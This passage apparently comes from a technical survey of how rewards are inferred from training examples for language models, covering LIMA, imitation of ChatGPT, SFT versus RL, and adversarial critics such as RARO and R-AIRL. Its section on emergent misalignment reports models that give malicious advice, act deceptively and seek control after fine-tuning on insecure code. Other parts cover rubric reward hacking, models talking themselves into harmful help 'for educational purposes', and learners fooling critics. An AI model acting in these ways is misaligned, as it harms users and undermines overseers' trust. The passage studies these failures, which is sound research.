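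Active IRD doesn't solve the lava problem either. A question could reveal how Alice felt about overnight flights because her training set contained them. But on a map without lava, rewards that differ only in their weight on lava lead to identical behaviour, so she would have nothing to compare. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and propose designing new training environments as well as new questions.

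In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method infers one reward from all of them. The reward written for an environment with lava can reveal how bad lava is, but only if someone thinks to include such an environment.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) uses a version of Lavaland to study a robot that can ask for help while it acts. The researchers trained a policy without lava, then blocked its usual paths with lava in three places. The policy walked through all three. With an extra layer of training, the robot learned when to ask, and a human overseer learned when to step in. In one example, the robot asks before it turns towards lava, and the correction sends it across grass instead. This is close to the follow-up questions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind, but the robot learns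 when to ask without inferring a distribution over rewards from the written one.

### Written rewards for language models

Direct applications of IRD to language models are hard to find, probably in part because they would take so much computation. In Lavaland, predicting how a robot would behave under a different reward means planning a route across a small grid, but for a language model it could mean training the model again. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that the Bayesian inference available at the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems. He regarded this line of work primarily as a tool for analysis.

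The idea carries over easily to the newsletter example. Suppose the designer settled on one point for each key term after trying this reward on accurate summaries by human writers. A reward that also required accuracy would have ranked those summaries the same way. A program that used IRD to interpret its reward would therefore be unsure how good a bare list of key terms is, even though the list scores highly. But almost every text is new in some respect, so a program that avoided everything unfamiliar could write very little. It would need to know which kinds of novelty matter.

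*CARE* (2026) addresses a similar problem in written rubrics that serve as training rewards. It distinguishes two faults. A criterion may have a loophole, or the rubric may fail to cover a new kind of reward hacking, much as Alice failed to mention lava. *CARE* treats an answer as hacking if it scores about as well as a reference answer but is substantially worse, and then rewrites the faulty criterion or adds a new one. This avoids the excessive caution of worst-case planning, but it repairs the rubric only after the model has begun to exploit it.

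Another response is to keep the proxy but rely on it less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that every proxy reward is imperfect and introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that calibrates methods for steering a trained model's answers towards a higher reward. Like worst-case planning, this hedges against a flawed proxy, but it does not require the system to infer what the designer wanted.

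In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) use a language model's behaviour to infer a distribution over the rewards it could be implicitly optimising. They criticise earlier methods for producing a single, overconfident estimate. Their approach could help reveal that a model has learned an objective its designers didn't intend, but the designers would have to supply the intended objective for comparison.

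## Training language models to imitate good answers

A pre-trained language model has learned only to predict how a text continues, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer from the text before it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as behavioural cloning, a method also used to train cars to copy recorded steering.

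Fine-tuning on example answers changes the model's probabilities, and we can interpret that change as a reward even though nobody specified one. This gives some idea of what the model learned from the examples.

### The reward implied by a change in probabilities

When developers do have a reward, they often train the model to maximise it minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. For a prompt x, the training maximises the average of

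r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over the answers y that the model gives. Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y|x) is the trained model's. In this formula β is the strength of the penalty, not a person's reliability. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the model hasn't changed and positive otherwise.

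The best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the policy above. Only the divergence depends on the choice of policy, and it reaches its minimum of 0 when the two policies are identical.

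*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A larger β gives the evidence less weight and keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. We can therefore use the implied reward to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to compare answers to different prompts, much as an expert's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state. If β is unknown, only the relative sizes of the rewards are meaningful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Both answers in a pair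 respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels out.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of answers with a polished opening from 2% to 20%, and the share of correct answers from 30% to 33%. Treating each group of answers as if it were a single answer, and leaving out the constant, the implied rewards are

polished opening: β ln(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.30β
correct answer: β ln(0.33 / 0.30) = 0.095β.

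Comparing each group with the answers that lack the feature removes the constant. Polish is then worth 2.51β and correctness 0.14β. If the two rewards add up, a polished wrong answer scores far higher than a plain correct one, and a learner trained to maximise this reward would mostly learn to write good openings.

Polish can get a larger implied reward than correctness even when the examples show both equally, so the larger reward is not evidence that the examples favour polish. Suppose every example is both polished and correct, and the model learns to match them perfectly. Both shares rise to 100%, and the implied rewards are β ln(1 / 0.02) = 3.91β for polish and β ln(1 / 0.30) = 1.20β for correctness. Polish gets the larger reward only because it was rarer in the starting model. The size principle favoured the 60-word rule over the finding rule for the same reason.

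Another possible explanation for the small gain in correct answers is that the model didn't know the answers. A few examples can show it how to begin an answer, but they can't supply every fact it will need later. The implied reward therefore reflects both what the examples have in common and what the model was able to learn from them.

The formula also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is pursuing a reward, because it defines an implicit reward for any policy that gives only answers the starting model could also have given (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The interpretation is more natural for a model that developers trained on a reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares such a model with its version before that training and uses the difference as a reward for training another model. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large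 Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) applies a similar formula to robots that learned by imitation. The resulting reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations rather than what made them good, so it encourages the robot to stay close to them and return to them if it strays.

### Two experiments from 2023

The debate about what fine-tuning teaches took shape in May 2023, with two experiments on models that are now long out of date.

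In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers had a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only highly rated answers that were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and not written in the first person.

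Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 88% met the requirements of the prompt.

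Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, fine-tuning would mostly raise the probability of a certain style, and the implied reward would mostly favor that style.

The results fit this hypothesis, but comparing preferences doesn't separate style from substance very well. Testing on held-out examples also has limits, because how well the model predicted unseen text unexpectedly did not track the quality of the answers it wrote. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose by hand which version of the model to keep, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

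In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested style and substance separately. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, using up to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

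Standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving gave a different picture. Imitating ChatGPT broadly brought no improvement on any of them, and more data did not help, whereas a larger starting model did. Meanwhile, the style of the answers came very close to ChatGPT's:

| Feature of the answers | LLaMA before | After imitation | ChatGPT answering again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's answer does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
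| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT, which scored 31%. Taken literally, the drop implies a reward of β ln(0.15 / 0.20) = −0.29β for giving the right answer, but the model had not learned to prefer wrong answers. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between the conversational training data and the format of the tests.

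The raters apparently mistook the confident style for substance. Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which the imitation model's explanation of a technical point has the same format as ChatGPT's but is completely wrong. People without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same trends as the judge.

Narrower imitation worked much better. After fine-tuning on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the same model scored 27%. But part of this gain may also come from style, because the test counts only exact matches and the examples taught the model to answer in a few words.

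### When style stops improving

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a small number of examples will be enough. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this on tasks such as school mathematics and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But reasoning kept improving notably with more examples, and task performance depended on it. Models could also learn new facts after pre-training and use them in later tasks.

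Such results can't refute the hypothesis if its defenders can redefine "knowledge" and "abilities" to fit them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises this vagueness and instead measures how long a program is needed to get strong performance from a given model. The program can include instructions or fine-tuning data, for example. In tests on two families of models, pre-training made strong performance accessible, and later training made the necessary programs much shorter. On this view, later training adds something substantial, even if the model already had the ability in some sense.

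### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on changed tasks

Performance in a changed setting is a better test of whether a model has learned a rule or just the form of the examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) uses this test to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward.

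One of their tasks was a card game. The model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, the prompt says that they count as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to navigate city streets, with directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of both tasks. They trained both methods from the same starting point, with equal amounts of computation:

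| Change from training to test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New direction words (accuracy per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Pictures of red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Street images from new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at every changed task, and RL made it better. Other researchers have found similar patterns, including in legal translation (*Reasoning Before Translation*, 2026). But RL had the advantage of a program that checked whether each answer was right, so the model didn't have to infer the standard from examples. RL also depended on imitation, since it failed when Chu and colleagues applied it to a model that had not first learned to follow the required format.

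*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the failure to the examples. If every prompt in the card game says that a jack is worth 10, the example answers fit both the rule "a jack is worth 10" and the rule "a jack is worth whatever the prompt says". Held-out examples from the same game also fit both rules.

Lin and colleagues built deliberately misleading tests to find out which rule the models had learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one prompt told the model to move with the numbers 1 to 4, but the game accepted only the words from training, such as "up". The fine-tuned models did nearly as well as on the original puzzle, because they ignored the new instructions and used the old words.

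Lin and colleagues fixed this by varying the prompts. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four direction words with random words and explained their meaning in the prompt. The models then did much better with unfamiliar instructions, and their success rate on the misleading tests fell sharply, as it should have. Like the editor's 200-word summary, the varied prompts separated two rules that had both fitted every earlier example. Harder puzzles also required examples with written-out reasoning. They took that reasoning from a model they had trained with RL, so imitation still depended partly on a reward for its success there.

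The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that RL typically trains on several attempts per problem, while fine-tuning uses one correct answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one answer per problem scored lower than RL. Fine-tuning did about as well as RL when it used as many attempts, about 138,000, and did better with a mixture of answers from two models.

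Most examples in the best mixture came from the model that had already gone through RL, so a reward had shaped the examples in this experiment too. About 98,000 of the 138,000 attempts had wrong final answers, yet adding them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts often contain correct intermediate steps. If so, the model benefited from the examples without inferring from them that the final answer should be right.

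### The same examples, different lessons

What a model learns from an example also depends on the model. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long written-out solutions from Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming problems. It gained less from training on varied mathematics problems whose solutions left out the long reasoning. Countdown involves only arithmetic, so the model had presumably learned something more general, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake.

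When stronger and weaker models were trained on the same long solutions, the weaker ones gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers. They seem to have picked up the length of the solutions rather than the method. Ren and colleagues also found that after one pass through a set of mathematics examples, performance on some other tasks had fallen, but after eight passes it had generally recovered and risen above the starting level. Researchers who test a model too early could therefore conclude that it has learned only surface features when it has not finished learning.

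### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Harmful examples provide striking evidence that models infer more than style. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then behaved badly on unrelated topics, for instance by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively, a result called emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes.

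The educational comparison is especially informative because it changes the apparent reason for the flaws. A model that had learned only a style of coding should have behaved the same way in both cases. The models behaved differently, which suggests that they took account of what kind of assistant would give such an answer to such a request.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect holds across model families and sizes, but its form depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations.

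Researchers still dispute why this happens. *Follow the Gradient* describes research from 2026 that found a shared internal representation of general misalignment in models given different harmful training, and that argues the broad solution fits the examples better and is more stable than a narrow one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. The model would then be losing a standard, not inferring a new one. Erosion alone doesn't easily explain why a stated educational purpose prevents the effect, or why different examples lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data, so the existing results can't settle the dispute.

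Even if a model infers a broad trait, that trait may not be the one intended by whoever wrote the examples. The insecure code could be explained by "this assistant is harmful when it writes code" or by "this assistant is harmful in general". Both explanations predict the training examples equally well, because all the examples are about code. If the model initially gives the general explanation ten times the probability of the narrow one, that ratio will be the same after thousands of examples. The model's preference between them therefore comes from its earlier training, not from the person who wrote the examples.

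The same tendency is useful when the author wants the model to learn a broad lesson. Someone who trains an assistant on a few hundred honest answers hopes it will be honest about everything else. But if those answers are also all cautious, or all agree with the user, the model could generalise that trait instead. Examples from other topics would help separate these explanations, as would examples in which honesty requires disagreeing with the user.

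Harmless examples can have unwanted effects too. Ren and colleagues' models became better at reasoning after training on mathematics solutions that a program had checked for correct answers, but they also became less safe, which tests on held-out mathematics problems would not have revealed. When given a harmful request, the models sometimes produced reasons to help, such as "for educational purposes", and then helped. Safety fell much more when the training solutions included the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had carried over the habit of working around obstacles, which is useful in mathematics.

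## A critic trained to recognise expert answers

Fine-tuning on expert answers ignores the answers the model would have given on its own. Another method uses the same examples to train a critic, usually a neural network, to distinguish expert answers from the model's, and rewards the model when the critic classifies its answer as an expert's. Nobody has to grade the answers or say what makes them good. However, the critic may rely on any feature that differs between the two sets of answers, even one unrelated to quality.

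### Training the critic and the learner in turn

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced this method for simulated bodies that learn tasks such as walking and balancing. Earlier IRL algorithms were often slow because they ran reinforcement learning again for each reward they considered. Those that used weighted features, like Abbeel and Ng's, could also reward only what was on the list. Ho and Ermon used a neural network instead of a list, and improved the reward and the policy together:

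1. Let the current policy act, and record what it does.
2. Adjust the critic's output D, the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. It should move towards 1 on the expert's recordings and towards 0 on the learner's.
3. Adjust the policy slightly so that it earns more reward, where the reward is −log(1 − D).
4. Return to step 1.

(Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the behaviour came from the learner, which leads to the same reward.)

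If the critic is as good as it can be, D depends only on how common a piece of behaviour is in each set of recordings:

D = p(expert) / (p(expert) + p(learner)).

Suppose the expert takes an action three times as often as the learner. Then D is 0.75 and the reward is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. For an action that the learner takes three times as often as the expert, D is 0.25 and the reward is only 0.29. The learner therefore earns more by shifting towards actions that the expert takes more often than it does. When the imitation is perfect and the learner takes every action as often as the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for all behaviour. The critic is then useless for grading anyone else's work, because it measures only how the expert differs from the current learner.

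Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control tasks, using programs trained on the true score as the experts. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, the learner matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. Learning from a critic also takes a lot of practice, about as much as the experts needed to learn from the true score. The conditions were favourable for a critic, because the expert and the learner had the same body in the same simulator and so differed in little except their behaviour.

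### Why the critic turns to surface features

Camera images contain many more features that a critic can use to recognise the expert. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue that reliance on irrelevant features becomes a bigger problem as the learner improves. At first, the critic can recognise the expert by either good performance or irrelevant features. As the gap in performance narrows, the critic has to rely on whatever other differences remain.

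Suppose that 95% of the newsletter editor's summaries state the main finding, and that 90% have curly apostrophes because of the editor's word processor. The learner's summaries have curly apostrophes 30% of the time. If the two features are independent, an ideal critic adds up the evidence from each, measured in log-odds, ln(D / (1 − D)). When the learner states the finding in 10% of its summaries, stating it raises the log-odds by ln(0.95 / 0.10) − ln(0.05 / 0.90), or 5.1. The other figures follow in the same way:

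| Learner's summaries that state the finding | Gain from stating it | Gain from curly apostrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 0 | 3.0 |

By the time the learner states the finding in half of its summaries, a curly apostrophe adds slightly more to the reward than the finding does. This does little harm if the learner can copy the apostrophes, since it then matches the editor in both respects. But if the editor's apostrophes are always curly and the learner's software always produces straight ones, the critic recognises every summary by the learner. D and the reward are then both close to 0, whether or not the summary states the finding.

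*SeMAIL* (2023) describes a case like this, in which a simulated cheetah learned from an expert shown against different video backgrounds. An ordinary critic gave the learner's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's, so the learner got almost no useful feedback. When the system first separated the cheetah's body from the background, the probability was close to 0.5 and could guide the learner towards the expert.

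### Robot arms and irrelevant blocks

Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations for each task. With the ordinary method, an arm learned to lift a block, but the method failed when the researchers added two more blocks to the workspace, even though the expert's arm and the learner's looked the same. They think the critic was recognising the demonstrations by details such as the positions of the other objects. A hundred demonstrations contain at most a hundred starting arrangements, few enough for a neural network to memorise. Behavioural cloning, which has no critic, did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

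In another experiment, they changed only the colour of the gripper in the expert's recordings, to imitate the wear a real robot might show after the demonstrations were recorded. The ordinary method got worse at lifting the block, even with some extra safeguards. This is a clean example of the test that edits a single feature. Nothing about how to lift a block had changed, so the critic must have been using the colour.

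TRAIL discourages the critic from relying on irrelevant features by giving it images in which only those features can distinguish the expert from the learner. The first few images of each recording are suitable because the arm has not yet done anything. If the critic classifies at least half of these images correctly, training reverses its objective on them, so it unlearns the features it was using. TRAIL also ends an attempt early when the critic's score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps success rare in the learner's recordings, so the critic can continue to treat it as a sign of the expert.

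With both measures, the learner matched the expert on all four main tasks and outperformed the expert at lifting when the grippers had different colours. When attempts were cut short but the early images were not used, the learner always did worse on the main tasks and failed completely at inserting a block. A comparison learner that received the true reward, one point for every step at which the task was complete, solved only the lifting task. The true reward gives no feedback until the first success, so an approximate reward that also scores partial progress can be better for learning.

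TRAIL works only if someone knows in advance that certain images contain nothing relevant. Żołna and colleagues do not try to automate the choice of these images, although they say that even an incomplete set of irrelevant features should help. They doubt that general techniques against overfitting would be enough. A surface feature is often easier to learn than a relevant one, and a critic that has to stay simple may rely on it even more. Irrelevant parts are harder to identify in written answers than in robot recordings, because even the first sentence of an answer may be good or bad.

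### Comparing a model's answer with the expert's

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; published at ICML 2026) applies the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Collections of expert answers rarely include the reasoning behind them. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason anyway, but it usually requires a verifier, a program that checks whether each answer is right. The paper's method, RARO, uses a critic instead.

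The method starts by looking for a reward under which the best policy would give the expert answers as high a probability as possible. With the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy gives answer a to question q a log-probability of r(a, q) / β − log Z(q), plus an amount that does not depend on the reward. When we slightly change the parameters of the reward, r(a, q) / β changes with the reward of the expert's answer, and log Z(q) changes with the average reward of the policy's own answers, because Z(q) is a sum over everything the model might say. The direction in which to change the parameters is therefore

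(1/β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over policy answers).

Here ∇r describes how the reward of an answer changes with each parameter. Every update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers, and anything the two sets of answers have in common cancels out. For instance, one parameter might be a weight on stating the main finding. If 95% of the expert's summaries state it but only 50% of the policy's do, the update to that weight is proportional to 0.95 − 0.50. The maximum entropy method adjusted its weight on motorway miles in the same way, by comparing recorded routes with predicted ones.

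Cai and colleagues first consider a critic that sees one answer at a time and labels it "expert" or "policy". As the policy improves, this becomes a guessing game, and random verdicts make a very noisy reward. In RARO, the critic instead sees the question and two unlabelled answers, one from each source. It writes out its reasoning, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The rewards are as follows:

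| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | τ_crit | τ_pol |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

For mathematics, Cai and colleagues set τ_crit to 0.55 and τ_pol to 0.6. The critic maximises its reward by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If the policy gives the same correct answer as the expert, a tie also gives the policy a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random one. In training, the critic settled on a tie in about 70% of comparisons.

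The same language model serves as both policy and critic, with different instructions for each role. This saves memory, and Cai and colleagues hoped it would also help the model generalise. Half of the critic's training pairs contain the policy's latest answers. The other half contain answers from a replay buffer, which stores all the answers the policy has given so far.

### Results in arithmetic, mathematics and poetry

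Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using small models with no special training in reasoning. The first was a version of Countdown in which the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. The second was DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. For the third, poetry writing, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each, and treated the original poem as the expert answer. GPT-5 also compared the models' poems with the originals.

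| Task | Size of model | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, correct | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the original | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

The Countdown result is impressive because the model learned to search for expressions from examples that contained only finished ones. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 combinations that failed, noting for most of them whether the result was too high or too low, and then found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The model trained by fine-tuning did not search this way, and letting it write more did not improve its accuracy. RARO's accuracy rose to 61.3% when the model could write twice as much at test time as in training. A critic that rewarded only how an expression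 looked would not have produced this behaviour.

Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here, however, because it trained the model to state an answer without reasoning. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower after fine-tuning than before. The strongest alternative that used no verifier rewarded the model for reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable, and it reached 49.3%. RARO's lead over that method is 8.2 percentage points, about half its lead over fine-tuning.

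The mathematics experiments also gave the critic a lot of help. It saw only the final answers, which leave little room for differences in style. Its instructions asked which answer was correct, not which came from the expert. In one example, it worked out an integral and chose the answer that matched its result. The critic therefore did not have to infer from the examples that correctness matters. It learned from them to judge correctness better, because it earned its reward only by choosing the expert's answer or declaring a tie. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for Countdown, and the researchers discarded the problems it could not solve, so the examples had already been checked for correctness.

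There is good evidence that the critic learned to judge correctness. After training, Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model answer each DeepMath problem 16 times and let the critic choose one answer through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. All 16 answers came from the policy, so the critic could not have succeeded merely by recognising their source.

Training on the critic's verdicts had raised the win rate in poetry from 1.2% to 25.0%, but the same kind of tournament did not raise it further. The critic apparently could not pick out the poems that GPT-5 would prefer to the originals. A poem also has far more surface features that a critic can use than a number does. All the originals came from one website, so the critic might have recognised some of them by their period or layout.

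The poetry results matter most for the method's purpose, since mathematics already has verifiers. A win rate of 25.0% corresponds to 64 of the 256 test prompts, compared with 15 prompts for fine-tuning. The policy was not trained on GPT-5's verdicts, so the improvement isn't just the policy exploiting its own reward. But GPT-5 had also written the prompts, and Cai and colleagues instructed it to consider how well each poem followed its prompt. No human readers judged the poems, so the experiment shows only that they moved closer to what GPT-5 prefers, which may not be what makes people value the originals.

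### When the learner fools the critic

A critic that sees only the policy's latest answers may forget how to detect older tricks. Suppose the newsletter program opens every summary with "The main finding is", regardless of what follows. The critic learns to reject summaries with this opening, so the program switches to "Researchers have shown". After a while the critic sees only the new opening and learns to reject that. If it has forgotten the first opening by then, the program can switch back, and the cycle can continue without either of them learning anything about findings.

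Cai and colleagues believe that something similar happened when they trained RARO without the replay buffer. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing up and down severely. The critic eventually declared a tie every time, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. The researchers do not identify any particular trick, so the evidence for cycling is the pattern of the rewards rather than the answers themselves. They also removed other parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

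| Version | Accuracy on DeepMath |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, for comparison | 35.7% |

Without the replay buffer, the method did no better than fine-tuning. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. That standard deviation reflects only the choice of test problems. Results might vary more across repeated training runs, especially since the method trains two components that depend on each other.

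The buffer did not stabilise training on poetry, where the rewards of the critic and the policy still oscillated. The policy's results on held-out prompts also oscillated, although they improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest two explanations. The critic may be reacting to temporary quirks in the policy's poems, or the critic and the policy may be moving between several equally good styles of poetry. The second would be fairly harmless, but we cannot tell from the rewards alone which explanation is right.

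The critic's explanations do not settle the matter either. In one example, the critic chose a poem partly for its "more static and inventive feeling" and criticised the other for "non-explicit time markers". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extract a compact, stable rubric from such comments, and that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. If its standard keeps changing, there may be no single rubric to extract. They propose distilling the critic into a simpler rubric-based model, which would at least give people written criteria to inspect.

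RARO is also slower than training with a verifier. Each step on DeepMath took about a third longer, and on Countdown the method needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy, because the critic has to learn to recognise expert answers before its feedback can improve the policy. Cai and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. They name scientific writing and web page design as possible next applications, since both have many good examples but few verifiers.

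### Rewards for individual steps of reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning as well as the final answer. A critic that compared these with a learner's attempts could easily learn to recognise the expert's style. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore changes what the critic has to separate:

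| Source | Labelled as good | Labelled as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Original reasoning | Reasoning with an error inserted |
| Learner | Reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer | Reasoning that reaches a different answer |

Both writers appear in both columns, so the critic can no longer tell the columns apart just by recognising the writer. The inserted errors serve a similar purpose to TRAIL's early images, since they show the critic that an answer can have the expert's style without being good. The labels are imperfect, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, and one slip can spoil an otherwise good solution.

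An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics tested different ways of labelling solutions for the critic. When the labels did not use agreement with the expert's answer, the trained model solved 31% of the problems, and the critic's reward correlated more with a solution's format (0.28) than with its correctness (0.18). With answer agreement, the model solved 56%. When the researchers also used inserted errors, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and the correlation with format fell to 0.11, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. This is direct evidence that a critic trained on expert demonstrations can learn mostly format, and that better labels can largely correct this.

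The critic scores individual tokens based on the log-odds that the reasoning up to that point belongs with the expert answers. Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. They used the scores for three purposes, with three models and three sets of questions. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the question sets covered school mathematics, medicine and a mixture of subjects.

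Training with the critic's scores as the reward produced a more accurate model than fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. That count uses the best of three scoring schemes for each combination, but scoring only the last token would also have beaten fine-tuning in seven. The gains were large only in school mathematics, where one model reached 85.8% compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. Most of the other gains were within the margin of error. More detailed feedback often made training less stable. With a score for every token, the same model fell to 38.4%, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

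The second use is reranking, in which the model writes 16 solutions and the critic picks the one with the highest average score. This beat a random choice among the 16 in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 points. The model that had fallen to 38.4% gained the most but remained well below fine-tuning. In a more demanding test, critics trained alongside other models reranked solutions from a fine-tuned model. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations, including 12 in which the critic had learned from a different set of questions. So these critics had learned something that carried over to new settings, which a format specific to one set of demonstrations probably would not.

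The third use is to find where a solution goes wrong. The researchers inserted one error into each of a set of correct mathematics solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's score. The best critic placed the drop within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time. Chance would have achieved about 56%, because this critic scored the text in blocks of 15 tokens. When the allowed distance was only one token, the best result was 65.8%, compared with about 12% by chance. But the researchers made these errors by changing numbers and arithmetic signs, much as they had done when training the critic. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a critic can locate errors a model makes by itself, for which Fanconi and colleagues give individual examples but no measured rate.

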